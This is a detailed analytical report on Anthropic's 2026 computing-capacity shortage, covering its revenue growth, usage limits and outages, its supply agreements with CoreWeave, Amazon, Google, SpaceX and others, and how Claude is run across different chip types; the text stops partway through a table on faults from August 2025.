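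## Why Anthropic wanted more capacity in spring 2026

Anthropic gave no reason of its own for the deal when CoreWeave announced it, but it has explained why it was short of computing capacity in general. Its sales roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and it had planned for much slower growth.

### Growth ahead of plan

The programmer Willison (2026) collected the run-rate figures that Anthropic published with its funding rounds and supply deals. The last column shows each figure divided by twelve, as an estimate of monthly sales.

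| Date | Run-rate revenue | Implied monthly sales |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $0.75 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | $1.2 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | $2.5 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | $3.9 billion |

Much of the growth came from businesses. In February, just over 500 business customers were each spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year. By April 6 there were more than 1,000, according to Anthropic (2026).

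In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) later reported quarterly revenue that supports the $30 billion figure, which some commentators had doubted at the time. First-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, an average rate of about $19 billion a year, which is roughly midway between the figures for December and April. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, which is close to the figure for May.

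Dario Amodei told a developer conference on May 6 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth per year but had seen 80-fold growth. He gave this as the reason for the company's "difficulties with compute", VentureBeat reported. The 80-fold figure is annualized, which the headline *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) omits. Sales that triple in one quarter would grow 81-fold in a year if they kept tripling every quarter.

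At tenfold annual growth, or about 1.8-fold per quarter, Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $9 billion to about $16 billion by the end of March. The actual figure was nearly twice that. The comparison is rough because Amodei did not say what starting point the plan used or how much spare capacity it allowed for.

Amodei had also chosen to be cautious about buying capacity. An AI developer has to order machines long before it knows how many customers it will have, and he has said that there is "no hedge on earth" against ordering too many. A week before the CoreWeave deal, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that he would rather lose some customers for a while than overbuy.

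### Why agents need so much inference

When Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described the demand in May, he named Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, which does office work. Both are agents, meaning the model works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, changing them and checking the result, with little help from the user.

An agent uses far more computation than a chat because at every step the model must take account of everything that came before. The amount of text is usually counted in tokens, the pieces that a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one.

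Suppose a user asks Claude five questions of 100 tokens each and gets answers of 400 tokens each, while a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. Claude Code starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 40 steps. At each step it writes 300 tokens, for example a command, and gets back 700 tokens of results. At the start of the last step, its record is 49,000 tokens long.

Providers save some of the work by storing calculations for earlier text and reusing them. The table assumes that reusing a stored token takes a tenth as much work as reading a new one, and that writing a token takes five times as much work as reading a new one. All these numbers are illustrative, and real tasks vary widely.

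| | Five-question chat | Bug fix | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens read | 500 | 37,300 | 1 |
| Stored tokens reused | 5,000 | 1,142,700 | 0.1 |
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 12,000 | 5 |
| Total cost | 11,000 | about 212,000 | |

The bug fix takes about 19 times as much computation as the chat, although the model writes only six times as much text. More than half of that computation comes from reusing the stored record, which grows with every step. A programmer who gives Claude Code ten such tasks a day needs about 190 times as much computation as someone who has one such chat.

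Growth in the number of users multiplies this effect. Lennart Heim, who researches the supply of computing power, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times the computing capacity.

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however much they use, unlike customers who pay by the token, so a heavy user can cost Anthropic more than the subscription brings in. Heim said this is why AI companies mostly apply usage limits to subscriptions. They could raise prices instead, but he thinks they currently prefer limits, which let everyone keep some access.

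### Usage limits and outages

Anthropic's machines were under the most strain during the American working day. From March 13 to March 28, Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limits except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). This gave subscribers a reason to move their work to quieter hours, though the offer could have been ordinary marketing.

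On March 26, Anthropic made users' five-hour allowances run down faster at peak times. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. He advised them to run token-heavy background jobs off-peak, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026). Anthropic did not change the weekly limits, which suggests that it mainly wanted to spread demand over the day.

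Some heavy users complained that they had used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, responded to the peak-hour limits by saying it would double its own, so the shortage gave it a chance to win over Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic needed computing capacity for research and training as well as for answering users. Heim cited reports that AI companies use around 60 percent of their capacity for research and development, which includes training new models. Axios reported, from a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours. This helps with a daytime shortage, but training takes longer when it has to make way for users.

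When Anthropic announced a larger agreement with Amazon later in April, it acknowledged that growth had strained its infrastructure. It wrote that the surge in consumer use had affected reliability and performance for free users and subscribers, "especially during peak hours".

The best evidence that a shortage caused the limits is that Anthropic relaxed them when it secured more computing capacity. On May 6, it announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers. It credited the SpaceX agreement and its other recent deals for the changes.

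The outage of March 2 is harder to interpret. Claude's website and apps failed that morning, and users sent about 2,000 reports to the monitoring site Downdetector. Anthropic said it had faced "unprecedented demand" over the previous week, according to GMT8 Press' *Claude from Anthropic and related application services were temporarily suspended* (2026). But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026) reported that most users who had problems could not log in, and logging in does not require an AI model.

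Accounts differ on how much the trouble affected the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Help Net Security reported that some API functions had failed. According to The AI Track's *Claude AI Down Twice in 24 Hours as Demand Surge Strains Anthropic*, Anthropic said that the main outage did not affect the API for businesses. If so, a rush of users probably overloaded the login system, and more accelerators would not have prevented the failure.

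### Worse answers from Claude Code

Many users also complained that Claude Code's answers had worsened, and some blamed the shortage. In late April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. It said it never degrades its models on purpose and that the systems that run them were unaffected.

The first change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, from high to medium. Long reasoning had made the program appear frozen, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Another change, on March 26, was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it on every turn, which made Claude "forgetful and repetitive", in the words of the postmortem quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic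 had fixed all three problems by April 20.

The bug was plainly a software fault, but the reason for the lower reasoning setting is less clear, because less reasoning also means less computation per answer. Anthropic said it made that change to shorten waiting times, and no public evidence contradicts this. Users still had some reason to suspect a shortage of computing capacity, because the bug appeared on the same day as the stricter peak-hour limits.

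### The gap before 2027

Four days before the CoreWeave announcement, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of new capacity, which it expected to start arriving in 2027. CoreWeave promised its first delivery in 2026. Anthropic probably wanted CoreWeave's machines to help it through the months before Google's arrived, but this is inferred from the dates, and neither company said so.

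The inference has some problems. CoreWeave was one of several suppliers with capacity to deliver in 2026, and others were due to deliver sooner. Under an agreement announced later in April, Amazon was to provide a meaningful amount of capacity within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. SpaceX was to provide more than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within a month of the May announcement. CoreWeave could deliver as late as December, too late to help with the limits of March and April.

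However, Anthropic could not count on all of this capacity when it signed with CoreWeave. It announced the Amazon and SpaceX agreements later, and SpaceX was an unlikely supplier because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year. Anthropic's sales had also just tripled in a quarter, so it had good reason to expect another shortage in the winter. It was still buying computing capacity at short notice in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

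CoreWeave was probably a small part of the plan. Anthropic left it out when it listed its other significant computing deals on May 6, although the list included 2025 agreements with Microsoft and the data center company Fluidstack. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) described its recent growth in capacity and named Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, but not CoreWeave.

### Other reasons to choose CoreWeave

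CoreWeave's explanation was that Anthropic would benefit from its "industry-leading performance and reliability". That is a seller's description of its product, though reliability would have mattered to Anthropic after the problems in March. Bloomberg described the deal as part of Anthropic's efforts to handle rising demand. This fits everything Anthropic has said about its position, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose CoreWeave over another supplier.

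Access to Nvidia's chips is a more specific reason. On April 6, Anthropic said that using several kinds of chip made its service more resilient and let it run each job on the hardware best suited to it. It was describing its general policy and did not mention CoreWeave. Anthropic could also get Nvidia chips elsewhere, including from Microsoft, with which it had a $30 billion agreement, so a need for them does not by itself explain the choice of CoreWeave.

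The supplier's quality may also have mattered. In early April, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality computing capacity because OpenAI was reserving so much of the best. CoreWeave had the top grade in his firm's ratings, so a contract with it would have been one way to avoid that. Anthropic has not said whether this influenced its decision.

Anthropic could plausibly have chosen CoreWeave for speed if the alternative was a new data center, since CoreWeave already had unsold power. But SpaceX could deliver sooner because Colossus 1 was already running and SpaceX had moved its own training to a newer site. CoreWeave's advantage was therefore having capacity available for 2026, when few suppliers did.

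The phased roll-out, with room to expand, would also have suited Amodei, who was worried about buying too much capacity. How much freedom it gave Anthropic depends on the undisclosed minimum commitment.

Bargaining power over Amazon and Google is the least convincing of these explanations. A customer with another supplier can more credibly threaten to leave, and Anthropic announced its much larger agreement with Amazon less than two weeks after the CoreWeave agreement. But negotiations over a commitment of more than $100 billion had very likely begun before April 10. Even at the highest estimate of its size, CoreWeave's contract would replace only about a tenth of the 5 gigawatts that Amazon may supply. In a shortage, Amazon could also easily have found other customers for its machines.

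## Anthropic's supply agreements in 2025 and 2026

CoreWeave is one of twelve suppliers whose agreements with Anthropic became public between October 2025 and November 2026. The others range from Amazon and Google to a cloud startup that launched a week before its deal.

### The agreements by date

The letter after each figure shows its source. S means one of the companies stated it publicly, F means it comes from a securities filing, and P means it comes from press reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

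| Announced | Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Length | Value | First capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2025 | Amazon (Project Rainier) | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 (S) | — | — | — | already running (S) |
| October 23, 2025 | Google | up to 1 million TPUs (S) | well over 1 GW (S) | — | "tens of billions" (S) | 2026 (S) |
| November 2025 | Fluidstack | — | — | — | $50 billion (P) | — |
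| November 18, 2025 | Microsoft, with Nvidia | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin (S) | up to 1 GW (S) | to May 2033 (F) | $30 billion (S) | by June 2026 (P) |
| April 6, 2026 | Google and Broadcom | next-generation TPUs (S) | several GW (S) | — | — | 2027 (S) |
| April 10, 2026 | CoreWeave | several Nvidia generations (S) | — | "multi-year" (S) | "multibillion" (S) | late 2026 (S) |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4, Graviton (S) | up to 5 GW (S) | ten years (S) | over $100 billion (S) | second quarter of 2026 (S) |
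| May 6, 2026 | SpaceX (Colossus 1) | over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (S) | over 300 MW (S) | to May 2029 (F) | nearly $45 billion (F) | May 2026 (F) |
| July 22, 2026 | AMD | AMD GPUs (P) | up to 2 GW (P) | — | — | — |
| August 4, 2026 | Volta | — | — | six years (P) | $10 billion (P) | — |
| August 26, 2026 | Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin (P) | about 460 MW (P) | six years (P) | $45 billion (P) | late 2027 (P) |
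| September 2026 | Akamai | ordinary processors (P) | — | seven years (F) | $11.6 billion (F) | — |
| By October 2026 | SpaceX (all agreements) | Nvidia GPUs (F) | — | into 2029 (F) | up to $120.5 billion (F) | in full by December 2026 (F) |
| By November 2, 2026 | Lambda | — | — | — | $34.9 billion (F) | — |
| November 10, 2026 | Microsoft and Google (additions) | — | — | to 2033 (F) | about $10 billion (F) | — |

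The agreements that specify a capacity total nearly 10 gigawatts, more than twice the power CoreWeave had under contract for all its customers in September 2026. Most of that capacity is stated as an upper limit, and the Amazon agreement accounts for half of the total. The total excludes the agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts", which Anthropic called its most significant computing commitment to date.

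The evidence for the Volta deal is the weakest. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) took the terms from a Bloomberg report. The terms of the Nscale deal also became public through Bloomberg, but the two companies have since named each other in securities filings.

### What the headline values measure

The values in the table measure different things, so they cannot simply be added up. The $100 billion for Amazon is what Anthropic has promised to spend over ten years. The first SpaceX figure is a monthly fee multiplied by the length of a contract that either side can end early. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took the $1.25 billion monthly fee from SpaceX's stock market listing documents.

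Some agreements have also grown since the announcement. Anthropic had signed further deals with SpaceX by October 2026. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, two and a half times the fee disclosed in May.

The Microsoft agreement started at $30 billion. Microsoft and Anthropic said in their joint announcement that Anthropic would also "contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt", which suggests that the gigawatt comes on top of the $30 billion. By late October 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The November 10 filing raised this to $49.2 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026).

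Google's total is the hardest to establish. Neither company gave an exact price for the October 2025 agreement, and no price was given for the April 2026 one. Anthropic's first prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion through July 2033. An earlier press report put the commitment at $200 billion over five years, and Zinner could not tell whether the two figures cover the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

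A week after the first prospectus, the minimum for Google had risen to $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. By November 10, it was $121.6 billion. The minimums for Google and Microsoft therefore rose by a combined total of about $11.4 billion between October 26 and November 10. Eastmoney describes roughly this amount as new commitments from the past month. These are the latest additions known from Anthropic's filings, and they went to existing suppliers.

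### Renting from a large cloud

Anthropic rents most of its long-term cloud capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the machines in their own data centers. These companies already have large fleets and keep building more, so they can deliver part of an order quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, about twice as many as Project Rainier holds by Amazon's count. The new agreement with Amazon was to add more Trainium2 chips within the quarter and large numbers of the newer Trainium3 later in the year, though the full 5 gigawatts will take much longer.

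Amazon and Google can offer lower prices because they design their own chips and do not pay Nvidia's profit margin. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its chips offer high performance "at significantly lower cost", and the head of Google Cloud made a similar claim for TPUs, but both were selling their own products. Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Trainium is better evidence, though Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and may have won the order partly for that reason. Microsoft's agreement is for Nvidia systems, so this saving does not apply to it.

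A large cloud provider such as Amazon also gives Anthropic access to customers and more locations. More than 100,000 organizations use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and some of the new capacity is for them. Amazon will provide more inference in Asia and Europe, close to Anthropic's users there.

Anthropic has some influence over the hardware it rents this way, which a smaller customer could not expect. Its engineers talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, and their experience of training Claude helps shape future Trainium chips.

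Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing capacity, but they also develop AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Long contracts reduce the risk of losing priority, since the supplier owes the capacity, but do little to keep information about Anthropic's business from its suppliers. A company that runs Anthropic's machines can see roughly how fast its needs are growing.

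### Renting from a GPU cloud

CoreWeave, Volta, Nscale and Lambda are much smaller than the three big clouds and depend more on each large contract. A GPU cloud often signs the customer first, then borrows against the contract to buy the chips. The customer's wait therefore depends on how much the supplier had ready at signing. CoreWeave already had unsold power and promised to deliver capacity within nine months, while Nscale will take more than a year.

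Nscale, a two-year-old London company, is developing the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia. Anthropic is to use the first of the campus's three buildings, where Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips should start running in late 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew during the summer, which left room for Anthropic. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, gives the same length and capacity for the deal.

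Under the public terms, Anthropic will pay an average of $7.5 billion a year for about 460 megawatts, or about $16 billion per gigawatt per year. That is about twice CoreWeave's average of $8.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from the newer Vera Rubin hardware, and recently opened sites held down CoreWeave's average.

The Nscale deal also shows roughly what a customer pays to rent instead of build. Planning documents put the cost of the campus at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips and the rest for buildings and an on-site power plant. The campus will have about 1.35 gigawatts, so the proportional cost of Anthropic's 460 megawatts is about $24 billion. Anthropic will pay $45 billion over six years. The other $21 billion has to cover fuel, staff, repairs and loan interest before Nscale makes any profit. Nscale will still own the buildings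 and power plant after six years, but the chips will be worth much less by then.

In return for the higher price, Anthropic does not have to raise the $24 billion itself. It also avoids giving more business to companies that compete with Claude. A dedicated cluster would give it much of the separation it would have in its own data center.

The main weakness of this form is the supplier's finances. Nscale had $51 billion of contracted revenue in August but had booked only about $100 million in a recent quarter. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nscale has promised Anthropic only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If Nscale fails to borrow the money, Anthropic could be left without capacity it had counted on for 2027. Lambda has already missed a deadline, although Anthropic said in November that it had no present intention of canceling. CoreWeave was safer in this respect because it already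 had a large fleet running.

Akamai sells capacity on similar terms, but its contract is for ordinary processors, or CPUs. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*, reported that the contract was meant to meet "accelerating CPU workload demands". The growth of agents probably explains much of this demand. When Claude Code runs a test or searches through files, an accelerator runs the model, but a CPU runs the test or search. Amazon's April agreement also included tens of millions of cores of its Graviton CPUs.

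### Taking over a whole site

SpaceX could deliver faster than any other supplier because Colossus 1 was already running. SpaceX began charging Anthropic in May 2026, the month of the announcement, at a reduced rate while Anthropic started using the site.

Sites like this are rare because few owners build a very large cluster and then no longer need it. Anthropic could not have planned on such an offer the way it could order capacity from Amazon.

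Anthropic seems to have paid more to get capacity quickly. It disclosed that capacity under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. SpaceX probably supplied the short-term capacity, given Bloomberg's report about its largest customer. A price per megawatt would be a better test, but dividing the monthly fee of $1.25 billion by the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 would not give one, because Bloomberg described the fee as payment for an expanded deal.

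As the only tenant, Anthropic can use all of a site's power and network for a single job or divide them as it likes. It cannot choose the chips, which were already installed. It also depends on SpaceX, which has an AI subsidiary that competes with Claude and could take the site back at short notice. Anthropic can also leave at short notice once cheaper capacity is available. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX capacity first, since it is the most expensive per month and the easiest to end.

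### Leasing chips and data centers

Under its Anthropic Direct program, Anthropic makes separate agreements for the building, chips, and operations that a cloud company would sell together. It first commits to a building and its power supply, which a partner develops. Closer to the opening, it chooses and leases the chips. A partner then runs the site. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the first such site opened in 2026 and that Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations.

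The size of Fluidstack's share is unclear. Stanciuc values Fluidstack's deal at $50 billion. Anthropic uses the same figure for its November 2025 pledge to invest in American computing infrastructure, and in April it called the agreement with Google and Broadcom a major expansion of that pledge. The $50 billion is therefore better understood as the size of a program than as a sum Fluidstack will receive.

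Anthropic owns little of the equipment it uses under any of these arrangements. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Leasing spreads the cost of the chips over the years in which they earn money. The chip leases under Anthropic Direct run for five years, and Forlini put their total rent at $125.2 billion before interest.

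This form of agreement is slow to start, since Anthropic generally arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and a new building can take longer. Committing to the building early shortens the later part of the wait, because Anthropic can fill the finished hall with whichever suitable chips are available. It also doesn't have to guess two years ahead which chips will be best.

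Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from the program and plans to replace some of its expensive short-term capacity with it. Anthropic no longer pays a cloud company's profit on the whole package, but it takes on risks that the cloud company would otherwise bear. Some of its power and building agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so it will have to find a use for those sites through several generations of hardware. Some of the planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has agreed to cover the fuel cost with no upper limit.

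Anthropic has the most control under this arrangement because it chooses the chips and the operator, and no competitor runs its machines. CoreWeave's customers pay partly to avoid the work of making these choices.

The AMD agreement is hard to classify under these forms. AMD designs chips and does not run a large cloud, so its GPUs have to be installed in another company's data center. Anthropic has attached conditions on pricing, financing and capacity to the commitment, which is for at most 2 gigawatts.

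### Supply tied to investment

Several suppliers also finance Anthropic. The table combines their announcements with the terms in Anthropic's prospectus.

| Supplier | Money provided | Further money offered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion by early 2026, $5 billion in April 2026 | up to $20 billion announced, up to $15 billion in the prospectus | computing capacity milestones |
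| Google | about $10 billion under an agreement of March 2026, plus earlier investments | up to $20 billion until December 2030 | revenue targets and terms of certain computing agreements |
| Microsoft | not disclosed | up to $5 billion announced in November 2025 | — |
| Nvidia | not disclosed | up to $10 billion announced in November 2025 | — |
| AMD | — | $5 billion, according to press reports | — |
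| Broadcom | — | up to $42 billion in loans | only for rent on leased chips |

Amazon's offer is the most closely tied to supply, because the money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. The maximum in the prospectus is $5 billion lower than the one Amazon announced, so Anthropic may already have drawn one step, but neither document confirms this.

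Google's further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic said it had always exceeded the targets, and by the end of June 2026 it had drawn none of the money. Google could also reduce the amount on offer by up to $10 billion if it bought shares in the stock market listing.

Broadcom lends Anthropic money rather than buying its shares. Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that the loans cover the rent on the chips Anthropic leases from Broadcom and carry 9 percent interest. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash as it falls due, so $1 billion borrowed for five years would grow to about $1.54 billion if it compounds once a year. This lets Anthropic use the chips long before it pays for them, but makes them considerably more expensive.

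Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. These would have converted into shares, but that would have pushed Amazon's stake above an agreed limit of 12 percent. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting the amount from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

Most of the money for Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors. Amazon has invested or offered at most $33 billion, about a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Google's recent investment and further offer together equal about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. These amounts give only partial support to the common objection that suppliers in such arrangements pay for their own sales. According to that objection, Amazon gives Anthropic money, Anthropic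 spends it on Amazon's machines, and Amazon's revenue rises without any new demand from outside.

Amazon also has a reason to invest because it owns part of Anthropic. It valued that holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, and Amazon must pay for chips and electricity out of the revenue from that commitment. However, the holding's value is unrealized, and it would fall if Anthropic could not get enough capacity to keep growing.

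The investments give suppliers little formal power over Anthropic. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent, though Google and Amazon can each waive their own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held primarily by "strategic business partners". Amazon's milestones may influence Anthropic more in practice, since they give it a financial reason to keep expanding on Amazon's machines even when another supplier has a slightly better offer.

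Akamai offered Anthropic a stake in Akamai, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The contract could grow by $9 billion, and each additional $3 billion that Anthropic spends releases more of a warrant, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, so it acts as a discount that is worth more if Akamai's share price rises. CoreWeave announced no investment by either company with its agreement, which appears to be a plain rental.

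### CoreWeave's place in the sequence

CoreWeave's agreement is the first in the table with a GPU cloud, unless one counts Fluidstack, which develops and runs sites for Anthropic. Before April 2026, Anthropic had obtained computing capacity mainly from the three big cloud providers. In the following six months it signed with SpaceX, Volta, Nscale and others outside that group. The CoreWeave deal was therefore an early sign that the big providers could not or would not supply everything Anthropic wanted.

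The same shortage can explain the CoreWeave deal and all the later ones. Anthropic would probably have approached other GPU clouds even if it had never signed with CoreWeave, so that deal did not necessarily lead to the others.

At least two of Anthropic's later contracts with GPU clouds are larger than CoreWeave's, which is likely worth at most $21 billion, judging by CoreWeave's backlog. Nscale's is worth $45 billion and Lambda's $34.9 billion. Volta's $10 billion contract and Akamai's $11.6 billion contract fall within the possible range for CoreWeave's, so either could be larger or smaller. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, compared with at most $4.2 billion a year for CoreWeave on a five-year contract.

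CoreWeave's contract may buy less power than the earlier estimate of 510 megawatts, which was based on CoreWeave's own average. At Nscale's rate, $21 billion over five years would pay for about 260 megawatts, around half that estimate. The true figure depends on the mix of chips, because older generations rent for less per megawatt.

A contract's value is a poor measure of its importance when capacity is scarce, because the delivery date also matters. Nscale's machines will not start running until late 2027, and Lambda's may never arrive. If CoreWeave delivers on time, Anthropic will have used CoreWeave's first machines for about a year before Nscale's start running. During that year, CoreWeave could be more useful than a supplier with a contract several times as large. It would still matter less than Amazon, Google or SpaceX, which are all due to supply far more capacity over the same months.

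Anthropic later bought capacity from two other GPU clouds, Volta and Nscale. CoreWeave had little capacity left to sell for 2027, so Anthropic may have gone to them because CoreWeave could not offer it enough, rather than out of dissatisfaction.

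## Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Amazon, Google and CoreWeave each supply Anthropic with a different kind of chip, and low-level software written for one kind will not run on another. Anthropic has therefore had to adapt the programs behind Claude to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and in 2026 it added AMD's GPUs. CoreWeave's machines use Nvidia chips, for which Anthropic already had working software.

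### What changes from chip to chip

A trained model consists of its parameters and a description of the calculations that use them, and neither has to change when the model runs on a different kind of chip. Anthropic can copy Claude's parameters from a TPU cluster to a GPU cluster as ordinary files. The model still breaks text into the same tokens and works through the same layers in the same order, but each kind of chip does the arithmetic differently.

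Kernels are the lowest-level programs that run on a chip. Each kernel carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and its speed depends on having the right data next to the arithmetic units at the right moment. Nvidia's GPUs divide the work among thousands of small threads, which programmers control through Nvidia's CUDA software. TPUs and Trainium chips instead pass numbers through large fixed grids of multipliers, so engineers have to redesign a fast GPU kernel to make it fast on a TPU.

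Engineers write only the most important kernels by hand and leave the rest to a compiler, which translates a general description of the model into instructions for one kind of chip. The compiler also merges and reorders operations to save time. Google's compiler for TPUs is XLA, and Amazon has its own for Trainium. Each compiler has its own bugs, so a correct program can work on one chip and give wrong answers on another.

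Chips also differ in the number formats they handle quickly. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625. If Claude gives two possible next tokens scores of 10.01 and 10.02, both become 10 in bfloat16, while a 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Shorter formats save memory and time, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support formats as short as 4 bits. But engineers have to check on each chip that the rounding doesn't harm the answers.

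A large model also has to be split across several chips, and the best split depends on the chips' memory and the connections between them. The table counts only the chips needed to hold the parameters of a hypothetical trillion-parameter model, with each parameter stored in one byte.

| | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Google Ironwood TPU | Amazon Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 192 GB | 96 GB |
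| Minimum chips for the model | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Chips in one closely connected group | 72 | up to 9,216 | 64 |

The chips are also networked differently. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, switches let every GPU reach every other equally fast. Google wires TPUs directly to their neighbors in blocks of 64, which it joins into pods of up to 9,216, according to Converge Digest. Data for a distant TPU has to pass through others, so a way of splitting work across chips that runs well in an Nvidia rack may be slow in a TPU pod.

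Poor tuning can waste most of a chip's capacity. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* compares three runs of one Chinese open-weight model on the same type of AMD chip between February and May 2026. Output per chip rose by up to 19 times as the software improved, though the later runs also split the work across two or four chips instead of eight. The February run took place four days after the model's release, when hardly anyone had tuned it for AMD, so the gain for a model already in service would be smaller.

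### Assigning requests and moving training jobs

Anthropic groups its servers into pools, and all the servers in a pool run the same model in the same configuration, such as one that accepts very long texts. When a request arrives, a router picks a pool that has the right model and spare capacity. The customer's choice of service limits which pools the router can use. For example, requests made through Amazon's Bedrock run on Amazon's machines, and Amazon runs most of Bedrock's inference on Trainium.

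Anthropic has more freedom with its own apps and API. Its prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. Forlini reported that Anthropic spent years building this layer and that the company credits it with lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier.

Inference suits this kind of sorting because requests are short and independent. Anthropic can keep copies of a model in many pools, send more traffic to whichever has room, and retry a failed request elsewhere. Moving a conversation halfway through is harder, because the calculations for the earlier text are stored in the memory of particular chips and another pool would have to redo them.

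A training job is harder to move. It keeps extra-precise copies of the parameters and running averages of past adjustments, which commonly add up to about 14 bytes per parameter. For the trillion-parameter model, that is 14 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for inference. Copying the data takes less than an hour on a fast connection, but preparing the other cluster takes much longer because training uses additional kernels to calculate the adjustments and needs its own split across the chips. Small rounding differences can also build up over many thousands of steps, and engineers may not notice for days that a run has gone wrong.

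Most of Anthropic's computing bill is for research and development. Less than a third of it went on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Some of the research work, such as small experiments, is easier to move to another kind of chip than a large training run. So is part of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task before each adjustment to the model. Generating those attempts is inference and can run on different chips from the adjustments.

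### The faults of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found three overlapping faults in its infrastructure and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). These faults were separate from the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Both times, Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand.

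| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Faulty token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | late August |
| Hardware | servers for very long texts, on several platforms | TPUs behind Anthropic's own API | TPUs behind Anthropic's own API |
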